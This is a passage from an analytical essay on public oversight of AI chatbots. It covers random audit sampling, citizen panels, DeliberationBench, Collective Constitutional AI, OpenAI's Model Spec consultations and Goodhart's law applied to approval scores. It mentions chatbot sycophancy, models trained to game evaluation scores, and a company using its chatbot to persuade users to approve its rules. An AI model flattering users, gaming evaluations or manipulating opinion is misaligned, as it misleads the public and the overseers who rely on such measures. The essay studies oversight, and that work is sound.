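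Audit sampling has an advantage over simulated publics and delegates because people judge what the system actually did. If auditors draw the sample after the conversations have ended, neither the company nor the model can single out the audited answers for special care. Audits would also add to the monitoring of systems already in use. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) cites a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology which found that such monitoring remains underdeveloped, while tests before release have become sophisticated.

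### What a faultless sample proves

Suppose reviewers check 3,000 random answers and find no faults. If the true share of faulty answers is *p*, the chance that *n* random answers contain none is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly

p = 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 answers it gives 0.1%, so if more than one answer in a thousand were faulty, a sample of this size would have less than a 5% chance of containing no faulty answers.

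This bound is almost the same whether the chatbot gives a million answers or a billion, which is why auditing scales so well. If each of the 3,000 sampled answers takes five minutes to review, the audit takes 250 hours. At the £15 an hour that Bakker and colleagues paid their participants, it would cost £3,750.

Even a low fault rate can mean a large number of faults. At a billion answers a day, a rate of 0.1% means a million faulty answers a day. That volume is a reasonable assumption, since people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*.

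| Answers checked, no faults found | 95% upper bound | Faults a day that the bound allows | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million | 250 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 | 25,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1,000 | 250,000 hours |

The true number of faults could be far below the bound, or zero. A million possible faults a day may be tolerable if each is a clumsy answer about tax policy, but not if each talks someone out of urgent medical care. Ruling out such rare faults by random sampling soon requires very large samples.

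The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every fault in the decisions they check. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 0.2%. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when no patient in a trial reports a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for one.

Reviewers may also disagree about what a fault is. Suppose five randomly chosen people review each answer and a majority decides. If a fifth of the public objects to a certain kind of answer, at least three of the five reviewers will object to only about 6% of those answers. The rest will pass, so the pass rate will barely reflect an objection that one person in five shares.

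### Small groups and stratified sampling

Blind users who rely on screen readers might account for 0.1% of the chatbot's traffic. They would receive a million answers a day, but a random sample of 3,000 of the chatbot's answers would include only about three of theirs, and there is a 5% chance that it would include none. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers can apply the rule of three to subgroups as well as whole trials. Three answers are too few for that rule, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate. Even if the reviewers accept all three answers, the chatbot could still be failing blind users more than half the time.

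The overall result would not show that faults were concentrated in one group. If the chatbot failed blind users half the time and never failed anyone else, a sample of 3,000 would still have a 22% chance of containing no faults.

Stratified sampling is a partial remedy. Auditors divide the traffic into groups, or strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. In a sample of 3,000 answers, they could take 300 from screen-reader users and 2,700 from everyone else. If they found no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate for screen-reader users would fall from 63% to 1%, while the bound for everyone else would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

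Auditing a separate sample of answers to screen-reader users helps blind users only if the auditors publish the result for each group. Suppose the auditors find faults in 30 of the 300 answers to screen-reader users and in none of the others. To estimate the overall fault rate, they have to weight each group by its share of the traffic. If screen-reader users account for 0.1% of the traffic, the overall fault rate is 10% of 0.1%, or 0.01%. The company could then truthfully announce a pass rate of 99.99%, even though one in ten of the chatbot's answers to blind users is faulty.

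Auditors also need to know which answers belong to which group. A company may have no record of who uses a screen reader, and many users would reasonably refuse to tell it their disability, religion or party. Auditors cannot create a stratum for a group nobody has thought of, so stratified sampling shares a weakness with the Polis score, which protects a minority only if the software has identified it.

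Some faults show up only across many answers. A chatbot might explain abortion law in thousands of conversations without stating an opinion, yet nearly always put the same side's best argument last. Reviewers who each read a few answers would probably accept all of them. Someone would have to compare many answers to the same question to find the pattern.

### Who reviews the answers

It is hard to find a working programme in which citizens regularly review random samples of a chatbot's answers. Companies can draw the samples, as OpenAI did when it used a 0.1% sample of certain users to describe how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. But describing how people use a chatbot is different from asking them whether its answers were acceptable.

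Proposals for auditing government AI tend to rely on officials. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests audit units inside US agencies, with outside checks by inspectors general and Congress's Government Accountability Office. A central office would give the most scrutiny to the systems that matter most, such as one that denies welfare benefits, and less to a chatbot that answers routine questions. These auditors would have expertise and access that a panel of citizens lacks. But if the dispute is about values, as with political opinions, the auditors' approval shows only that officials found the answers acceptable.

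A company could also afford to check every answer by having a second language model review them. The pass rate would then be a prediction of what people would endorse, with all the problems of such forecasts. People could check the second model too. Suppose it reviews a million answers and flags 2,000, and people then review a random 3,000 of those it passed. If they find nothing wrong, then by the rule of three there could still be up to about a thousand missed faults among the million. The number of answers people have read therefore still limits what anyone can claim.

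*Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, points out that human oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, as well as on how competent the reviewers are. If a system forwards only its low-confidence answers, reviewers may do useful work, but they will never see its high-confidence mistakes, and their pass rate will not apply to the rest of its answers. Random selection avoids both problems, so a company that sends doubtful cases to reviewers should also send some random ones.

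### What a pass rate leaves out

A pass rate does not show who chose the rule being audited. If the company's executives wrote it, a pass rate of 99.9% means that the chatbot nearly always does what they wanted. The same figure would mean more if a citizens' assembly had written the rule, because the audit would be checking whether the company had kept to a public decision. Reviewers could also ask users whether the rule is good, but most audits would have to take it as given.

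The people who receive the answers usually have no part in the audit either. A reviewer reading a transcript may see a harmless sentence of political commentary, but a blind user had to listen to it before she could reach her answer. If auditors check 3,000 of a billion answers, the chance that they check hers is three in a million. An audit can estimate how often the chatbot wrongs people, but someone it has wronged still needs a way to complain and a person who has to respond.

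A pass rate also doesn't determine what happens after a failure. Some election audits escalate to a full count when the sample looks wrong, but a company that finds 30 faults in 3,000 answers could retrain the model, apologise, or decide that 99% is good enough. *Beyond accuracy* recommends that organisations record who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, similarly describes escalation procedures with set triggers, named people and response times. A company that adopted these measures would be committing itself before it knew whether the result would be embarrassing.

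Without such commitments, auditing can become a ritual. *The Audit Society* (1999), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, attributes the rapid growth of audits in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, in fields from medicine to teaching, to political demands for accountability and control. Power argued that people expected more from audits than audits could deliver. The organisation being checked may also change its work to make it easier to audit. For instance, an AI company might replace a rule about fairness to both sides, which is hard to check, with a ban on the words "I think". Reviewers can check for those words in seconds, but the chatbot can avoid them and still be biased.

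Review can become a formality. *LAAF* distinguishes formal sign-off from substantive review, in which people examine the evidence and reasoning behind an output. It reports repeated warnings that overloaded reviewers lapse from substantive review into formal sign-off, especially when the output is fluent, as a chatbot's answers nearly always are. A reviewer who has approved 400 answers in a row may not read the next one closely, but her approval of it will count as much as her first.

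Power objected that a narrow kind of audit had displaced other kinds of accountability, including local and face-to-face ones, but he did not want to abolish audits. He wrote in The Independent in the 1990s that business and the public sector tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside checks. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), he added that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may even enhance them. His worry applies to a company that uses its pass rate as a reason not to hear complaints or consult the public, and much less to one that audits its decisions, hears complaints and consults the public.

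Gasser and colleagues make a similar point about AI. They propose that engineers, independent researchers and affected users meet periodically to ask whom the system hurts, how anyone could tell it had failed, and who is entitled to raise the matter. They also propose using several measures that constrain one another instead of a single score. A chatbot company could publish the fault rate for each group next to the number of complaints it had upheld, so that discussion would continue even if the average was good.

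### Scoring models against a panel of citizens

Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, propose bringing the public into the test itself. They are concerned with models that governments buy, such as Poppy, an assistant for California state employees. Officials who rely on a model may gradually absorb its assumptions, and nobody currently measures how far its reasoning differs from the public's. Their measure, public reasoning fidelity, would work as follows:

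1. A committee of experts and members of the public writes hypothetical cases for one field, such as policing or the courts, and keeps them sealed until the test.
2. A panel drawn by lot reads a factual record and the competing arguments for each case, decides what should happen and gives its reasons.
3. The models receive the same material.
4. The committee compares each model's decision with the panel's. It also checks whether the model's reasoning reflects the same concerns, priorities and limits.
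5. Agencies give a significant preference to the models that come closest.

Nobody has built a system for auditing a sample of AI decisions yet. Frazier and Reddie want Congress to create a Commission on Public AI Use to run one. No party could hold more than a bare majority of its seats, and members would serve staggered six-year terms so that a new president could not simply replace them.

The proposal fixes several weaknesses of an ordinary audit. Citizens set the standard after hearing both sides, and a model loses marks if it reaches the panel's answer through reasoning the panel rejects. In the chatbot's case, this could distinguish a model that withholds its political views out of respect for users from one that withholds them because opinions are bad for business, provided the model's stated reasons are its real ones.

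Frazier and Reddie admit that the measure rewards similarity rather than quality. If the public is mistaken or poorly informed, a model scores higher by repeating the mistake than by reasoning its way to something better. They identify this as a Goodhart problem, because once agencies buy models based on the score, developers will train for it and may neglect methods that would help their models reason better than the public. They compare the result to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear.

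Sealing the cases prevents developers from training on the answers, but it gives outsiders less reason to trust the audit. Truong, Wang and colleagues describe the same dilemma for AI tests in general, since developers may train on any test that is public. Sealing also solves only part of the Goodhart problem. A developer who has never seen the cases can still train a model to imitate how ordinary citizens reason, and that model would do well on any new case while still having the fault that Frazier and Reddie fear.

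On subjects that split the public, such as abortion or immigration, Frazier and Reddie would check whether a model can present the competing positions fairly, instead of comparing it with an average view that almost nobody holds. On technical subjects, experts would prepare the record and the panel would still decide, although Frazier and Reddie acknowledge that the score would then be only as good as the committee that prepared the record. They also want officials to be able to choose a model that differs from the public, as long as the difference is visible and they can justify it.

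This last remedy seems the most useful because it makes the score a reason to ask questions. But it is hard to reconcile with the significant preference in procurement, which gives developers a financial motive to raise the score whatever the reason for the difference. An agency could keep most of the benefit by publishing the comparison without automatically favoring the closest match.

Someone has to decide whom to draw a panel from, even if no one can pack a lottery, as Frazier and Reddie argue. For immigration cases, they want the panel to reflect the demographics of the communities that appear before immigration courts. A policing panel could reflect the whole country or the neighbourhoods with the most arrests. Those two panels might well disagree, so the choice between them could determine which model wins before any citizen has read a case.

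### Comparing a chatbot's influence with deliberation

Even a chatbot that never volunteers an opinion can change people's political views through the facts and arguments it selects. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tests this influence by comparing how people's opinions change after talking to a chatbot with how they change in a deliberative poll on the same questions. It treats similar changes as some reassurance that the chatbot influences people in an acceptable way. An advantage of this standard is that people need to agree only on what a good process for changing opinion looks like, not on which way opinion ought to move.

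The researchers used four American deliberative polls, held between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants, as their standard. The polls covered 65 policy proposals on taxes and benefits, voting, climate and energy, and chatbots. The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans online and randomly assigned each of them a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average. The rest, a control group, talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on a scale from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

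Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. The association was statistically significant for the questions about US policy (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01), but did not appear in the control group. Discussing the topic therefore seems to have caused the change, and the control group makes this better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. The association is unlikely to be chance, but the p-values do not measure how closely the chatbot results resemble those of the polls.

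The resemblance was also incomplete, because the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls but was essentially unchanged after the chatbot conversations. The overall spread of opinions fell in the polls and rose slightly after the conversations, although the rise was not significantly larger than in the control group. Sycophancy might explain these differences, since a chatbot may challenge its user less than a fellow citizen with opposing views would, but Hewitt and colleagues did not test that explanation. Average opinion can evidently move in the same direction as in a deliberative poll without people moving closer to those they disagree with, and that convergence is one of the main attractions of deliberation.

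In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt warn developers not to train models towards a higher score. They explain that a perfect correlation is not the ideal, because a different random panel might have changed its mind differently, and a chatbot could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments. They treat a correlation of zero or below as a cause for concern and recommend using other tests alongside theirs. DeliberationBench is therefore better suited to detecting problems than to grading models. But the warning relies on developers' restraint, particularly if companies include the score in the documents they publish with each new model, as the researchers hope.

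The standard also goes out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect many of the remaining questions to need new polls soon. Gasser and colleagues would give every major evaluation framework a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless someone shows that it still works. For DeliberationBench, this would mean regularly paying for new deliberative polls, which its creators consider feasible with enough funding.

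They are less optimistic about running an experiment with thousands of people for every new model, so they plan to use simulated users, checked against the existing experiments, and to bring in real people only when a simulation gives an unusual result. This would be much cheaper, but it relies on language models to predict how people change their minds. Jang and colleagues' simulated citizens changed sides almost as often when nobody was arguing with them as when someone was. As with Leike's contest button, people would need to check some of the cases that the simulation passes.

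## Writing and revising AI constitutions from public input

Auditors can check a chatbot's answers only against existing rules, which company staff usually write. But in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let a sample of Americans propose and vote on principles for an AI constitution. Two years later, OpenAI asked people in 19 countries to judge possible chatbot answers and used the results to revise its Model Spec.

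### Collective Constitutional AI

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe the first of these experiments in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 US adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, but left out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023, about 42% of Americans had not heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded a large part of the public.

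The researchers also framed the question by telling participants that their input would become rules for training a chatbot and showing them 21 opening statements, seven of them based on the constitution Anthropic already used. In an earlier trial without examples, people had often proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. Participants used a version of Polis that required them to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.

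Only 275 statements remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that a change to the constitution could not achieve. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. This makes sense for training a model, but it limited the agenda to what the training method could change. A request for Anthropic to publish tests of its chatbot's political leanings would have fallen outside that agenda because it concerns the company's conduct, not the model's.

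The researchers then ranked the statements by Polis's group-informed consensus score and took the highest-scoring ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. They wanted a document of similar length so that Anthropic's training method would be more likely to work. The lowest score that qualified was 0.723. Polis had found two opinion groups, so a statement needed roughly 85% support in each. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, lower-scoring statements would have qualified too.

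A bare majority was far from enough to get a principle in, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) understates the protection for minorities when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But the smaller group could only keep principles out. It could not get one in without the larger group's support. Unfamiliar ideas were also at a disadvantage. Suppose a participant proposed that chatbots should put the answer first for people who use screen readers. If 80% of each group agreed and the rest passed because they had never used a screen reader, the score would be 0.64 and the statement would fail, even though nobody voted against it.

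Next, the researchers edited the winning statements, merging those that overlapped so that an idea many people had submitted counted once. They did this because participants had not seen every earlier statement before writing their own, so the repetition might have been accidental. But merging also removed a possible sign of what people cared about most. Anthropic's own constitution, by contrast, used the word "harmless" six times.

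They also reworded each statement as an instruction for choosing between answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This changes the meaning, because an answer can be the more respectful of two and still be rude. Similarly, a ban on volunteering political views would become a preference for the answer with fewer unsolicited political views.

Finally, the researchers trained two models, one with the public's constitution and one with Anthropic's. For both, they used Anthropic's usual method, in which a model judges which of two answers better fits a principle, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Everything else was the same, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

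### Results for the model and for the procedure

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's constitution emphasized objectivity, impartiality and accessibility more. The model trained on it was less biased on all nine dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out the information needed to answer it. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which the public's constitution mentioned explicitly.

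The model trained on the public's constitution was not noticeably less capable than the one trained on Anthropic's. It answered 72.3% of general knowledge questions correctly, against 72.4% for Anthropic's, and 85.6% of school maths problems, against 85.2%. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. The results on harm are less clear. Huang and colleagues report a 22-point gap in favour of Anthropic's constitution, which corresponds to raters preferring that model about 53% of the time. They call this only just significant and treat the models as equivalent in their abstract. However, their results table labels the same row "harmfulness", which would reverse the finding.

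The public-constitution model more often declined to give its opinion on political questions, probably because of its principles about impartiality. As a result, its answers matched the survey answers of every political group less well, by two to three percentage points. Following the principles the public chose can therefore make a model's answers less like the public's own. The public-constitution model was also more willing to answer controversial factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

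All of these tests measure the model rather than the procedure used to write its constitution. Bias might have fallen just as much if an Anthropic employee had added a principle about disability without consulting anyone, and a rise in bias would not have made the vote unfair. The people who rated the models came from a commercial pool, and none of the tests involved asking the 1,002 participants whether the final constitution reflected what they wanted.

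The tests do not even show how closely the model follows its constitution. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a particular principle. Huang and colleagues also left the model to settle conflicts between principles. For example, the public had not decided whether impartiality should outweigh clarity if a chatbot could not present both sides of a dispute in a short answer.

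The better argument for the procedure is that participants had an equal chance to propose and vote on statements, and that anyone can inspect the published data. Huang and colleagues do not claim that the result expresses the will of the American public. They suggest that future participants see examples of a model's behaviour and discuss the principles with one another, which would bring the exercise closer to a mini-public.

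### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI started from example answers instead of principles. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people took part, a third of them in the United States. All could read English. OpenAI chose the prompts, mostly on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking, in their native language if they wished. They also wrote their own criteria for a good answer.

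To compare participants' preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants did not review the Spec itself. Their rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. The largest disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, not public approval of the Spec itself. OpenAI says that a different model might interpret the document differently. The ranker's earlier training had also included data on human preferences, so some of its agreement with participants may come from having learned what people tend to like, regardless of what the Spec requires.

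OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed edits. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. In the other, a language model found the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI expects the human-led method to work less well as the number of participants grows.

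OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the study could not reveal. They adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI also said that public input was less likely to change rules with more authority over the model, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override.

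OpenAI gives understandable reasons for caution. Someone ranking answers might like a persuasive political message without considering what would happen if a campaign sent tailored versions to millions of voters, or approve of erotica without thinking about children's safety. But participants in a citizens' assembly would hear about such risks before reaching a judgment. OpenAI designed its study without presenting these risks to participants, then had its own staff weigh them afterward.

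OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask participants whether the proposed edits reflected what they had meant. A participant who marked down a preachy answer about abortion might have objected to its tone, its politics, or the chatbot offering a view at all. Each objection would justify a different change to the Spec. OpenAI could easily have checked by asking a few dozen participants to review the draft edits.

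### How the two documents stand in late 2026

OpenAI released a first draft of the Model Spec in May 2024 in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* and *Model Release Notes* describe five later updates up to August 2026.

| Update | Main changes | Public input mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | New version of the first draft | Feedback on the first version; pilot studies with about 1,000 people |
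| September 2025 | Rules for AI agents; order of authority between instructions | Several improvements from collective alignment |
| October 2025 | Users in mental distress; emotional reliance on chatbots | None |
| December 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | None |
| August 2026 | Chatbots' relationships with teenagers; false premises in questions | None |

OpenAI admitted that the pilot studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives, although they led to some changes. The September 2025 notice mentions the collective alignment exercise in one line, after longer passages on agents and authority.

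Outsiders may have had influence even where the table entry is empty. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that many changes have come from public feedback, including feedback forms and published criticism. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and a group from different parts of the company approves the final version. People outside OpenAI can complain or make suggestions, but they have no vote and no right to a reply. OpenAI has also released tests that compare its models' behaviour with the Spec, which addresses one weakness of the Anthropic experiment.

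Anthropic published its first constitution in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026, according to Techzine's *Anthropic publishes new constitution for AI model Claude*. The first was a list of principles, while the new one explains Anthropic's reasons at length, hoping this will help Claude handle situations that no rule anticipated. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the new constitution as a crucial part of training. At the end of November 2026, it was still the final authority on what Anthropic wanted Claude to be, according to *Claude’s Constitution*.

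That page credits people "at Anthropic and beyond" and several Claude models with contributing to the text. But Frazier (2026) writes in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* that no formal democratic oversight shaped it. Customers can give Anthropic feedback if Claude's answers don't fit the constitution, and the company expects to change the document as AI develops.

The new constitution is also harder for the public to discuss than a list of principles. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility, which makes it difficult for people who can't follow the text to ask for changes. The legal scholar Yuval Shany argues, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that a company which thinks its document is inaccessible to the public should also publish a version suited to the public.

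### Minority views lost in summaries

OpenAI's researchers could still read the comments of 1,000 people. A consultation with 100,000 people would probably need a language model to summarise the comments. Enríquez and colleagues favour this use of AI but warn that such summaries often underrepresent minority views, citing several studies, including one by Zhu and colleagues from 2025.

In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) looked for this problem in Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy. The government received over 64,600 responses from 11,383 people and processed them with language models and human reviewers. Mahajan compared the official summaries on education and public trust with about 2,500 and 2,750 of the original English submissions, respectively.

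Each summary had six sentences. Mahajan turned every submission and every sentence into a numerical representation of its meaning, and gave each participant a coverage score:

c(i) = max<sub>j</sub> cos(e<sub>i</sub>, s<sub>j</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> represents participant *i*'s submission and *s*<sub>j</sub> represents sentence *j* of the summary. The cosine is higher when two texts are closer in meaning, and the score depends on the summary sentence closest in meaning to the submission. Mahajan counted participants as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below the average.

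By this definition, the education summary excluded 16.9% of participants and the trust summary excluded 15.3%. These percentages mean little by themselves, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution falls that far below its average. It is more worrying that the excluded people had so much in common. They included 88% of a group that distrusted technology and its oversight and 79% of a group that criticised educational technology, but nobody from the group focused on workforce skills.

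The two groups the summaries represented worst were both highly critical, but the summaries did not simply filter out criticism. The education summary covered nearly all the views of one group of AI sceptics, while the trust summary missed half the views of a group that wanted transparency and regulation.

Mahajan also replaced the official sentences with six randomly chosen submissions, and repeated this 2,000 times. On average, the random submissions covered participants better, scoring 0.565 versus 0.514 for education and 0.579 versus 0.533 for trust. Part of this difference may be stylistic, since one citizen's comment probably sounds more like another's than like a government report. Mahajan found that a submission's tone, length and unusualness all helped predict its coverage. The study also had no summary written entirely by people for comparison, so the results cannot show that language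 models caused the omissions.

Even so, an AI company should take the result seriously. People who distrust the company are likely to raise objections that its staff have not considered, and a summary that omits those objections will make the staff's view look more popular than it is. Mahajan's software lets organisers see which submissions a draft summary misses, so they can correct the summary before anyone acts on it.

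### Whether revision corrects mistakes

OpenAI counts the ability to revise the Model Spec among its main criteria for success. If OpenAI can fix mistakes in later versions, the first doesn't have to be perfect, and a flawed consultation does less damage. But some people would argue that revision corrects mistakes only if the people affected can help decide what gets considered for revision.

In October 2025, OpenAI extended its guidance on self-harm to users who show signs of delusion or mania. It could make that change without giving anyone outside the company a right to demand it. Frequent updates help a company quickly correct the mistakes that it notices and wants to correct.

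The claim is much more convincing when a company does not notice a mistake or has a reason to keep it. Suppose internal tests show that most users enjoy a chatbot's political commentary. The blind user who has to sit through it can fill in a feedback form, but if nobody takes up her complaint, the company could publish ten more versions of its constitution without considering the problem.

In OpenAI's exercise, someone with a problem involving screen readers could have described it when explaining a ranking. But OpenAI was looking for patterns across prompts it had chosen, and if none of those prompts involved screen readers, the comment would probably have looked like an isolated remark. In the Anthropic experiment, the same person could have written a statement about the problem and had other people vote on it.

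The public's constitution included a principle that the model should prefer answers that were accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities, while Anthropic's had no specific focus on accessibility. An open agenda seems to have helped fill a gap that the company's staff had left. But the experiment had no second round in which disabled users could try the trained model and report whether the principle had worked. A general preference for accessible answers might still leave the political commentary in place.

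### A public council for AI constitutions

Frazier proposes a permanent People's AI Constitution Council that would revisit the subject regularly. Its 100 members would be chosen by lot from across the United States and serve for two years. They would spend their first three months learning about AI and the debate over constitutions, then select three constitutions. Some federal contracts would be open only to companies that train their models on one of the three.

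The Council would choose constitutions but not write them. Candidate constitutions would come from AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered at least 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would check them for missing elements and serious risks. The chosen constitutions would normally last two years, after which the next Council could keep, amend or replace them.

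This would give citizens more power than either company has offered. Employees had the last word in both consultations, whereas a company that rejected the Council's choices could lose government business. Frazier expects other large customers to prefer the approved models too. He also has good reason to use a lottery, since a council of 100 people with time to study the subject does not depend on mass turnout. Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, but too few took part.

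Three constitutions would weaken the public's influence somewhat, because each company could pick the one that required the fewest changes. If one forbade chatbots to volunteer political views and another allowed it, the companies would still decide that question. But a single constitution would force one answer on a divided country, and users might value a choice.

It is also too hard for citizens to put an issue on the Council's agenda. To challenge one rule between Councils, a group of blind users would have to write or find a complete constitution, gather 100,000 signatures and persuade the next Council to make it one of the three. The government body could recall the Council earlier if AI capabilities had changed, but Frazier gives citizens no such power. The Council could fix much of this by hearing proposals to amend a single rule, with a threshold of perhaps a few thousand signatures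 and a duty to explain any refusal.

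## What happens when the scores become targets

One of OpenAI's two methods for revising the Model Spec already used an agreement score as a target, although staff reviewed the edits that raised it. A company that skipped the review could draft thousands of edits and adopt whichever scored highest. Goodhart's law suggests that the winning edit would be less popular than its score indicated, and it might even be worse than one chosen from fewer drafts.

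Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 discussion of monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". It describes four ways this can happen, which often occur together.

### Four ways a score can fail

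Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a model forecasts how many people would accept each of a hundred chatbot rules, the top rule probably ranks first partly because it is popular and partly because the model overestimated its popularity. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable for any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, a measure works for ordinary cases but fails for extreme ones. Broad support is usually a fair sign that a statement is a reasonable compromise. But the statement with the most support might be "a chatbot should handle political questions appropriately", which nobody opposes because it commits the company to nothing. Simulated raters would be especially likely to approve such empty wording if they were as easy to satisfy as the personas in Anthis and colleagues' discussions of AI swarms.

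Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the measure without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't help them learn. Similarly, an AI company could raise approval of a rule without improving the rule, by having its chatbot argue for it.

In adversarial Goodhart, other people with their own goals respond to the measure. A campaign group could tell its supporters how to vote in a Polis conversation, or a user could instruct her delegate to be stubborn. The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar observation, now called Campbell's law, that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number.

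### Choosing the best of a thousand forecasts

It is possible to calculate how much luck contributes to a winning forecast. Suppose a company drafts 1,000 rules and a model forecasts how acceptable the public would find each one. Call a draft's true acceptability V and the model's error X. The company sees only the score, S = V + X. If V and X are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, then

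expected V = S × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Var is the variance, a measure of how widely values spread. If the errors vary as much as the true values, the fraction is one half, so half of any draft's apparent advantage is error.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve averages about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The scores spread √2 times as widely as the true values because they also contain the errors. The winning score is therefore about 4.6 and the winner's expected true value about 2.3, both in standard deviations of the true value. The table shows the same calculation, in the same units, for other numbers of drafts.

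| Drafts | Winning score | Winner's expected true value | True value of the best draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

Suppose the average draft would win 50% approval and the standard deviation is ten points. The model would forecast 96% for the best of 1,000 drafts, but a real vote would produce about 73%. That is still a good result for the company, since it is far above 50% and even perfect forecasts would have led to only about 82%. But the company would be wrong to announce that 96% of the public supports the rule.

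A less accurate forecasting model would give the winning rule a higher score. If the variance of the errors were four times that of the true values, the winning score would rise from 4.6 to 7.2, while the winner's expected true value would fall from 2.3 to 1.4. A company that chose the model whose winning rule had the highest predicted agreement would therefore choose the less accurate model.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems in AI, suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to overcome, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. This advice works here if the company knows how large the errors are, which it can learn only by comparing forecasts with real votes. The company could also poll people on the winning rule.

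Discounting the scores cannot correct systematic errors. Canada's official summaries of its AI consultation left out many objections from people who distrusted technology. A model that learned public opinion from such summaries would overrate the rules those people dislike. Halving all the scores would not change the ranking, and searching through more drafts would turn up more rules that score too high because those objections are missing.

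### When a few errors are enormous

Bell curves make very large errors extremely rare. Other distributions have heavy tails, so the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is an example, because a few people own thousands of times more than the average.

If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, a very high score usually reflects both a high true value and an error in the draft's favor. If the errors have much heavier tails than the true values, a very high score most likely comes from a huge error on an ordinary draft. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, if a company keeps raising the score that a draft needs to pass, the average true value of the passing drafts falls back to the average for all drafts. If the errors are independent of the true values and have light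 enough tails, the average true value of the passing drafts keeps rising instead, provided true value has no upper limit.

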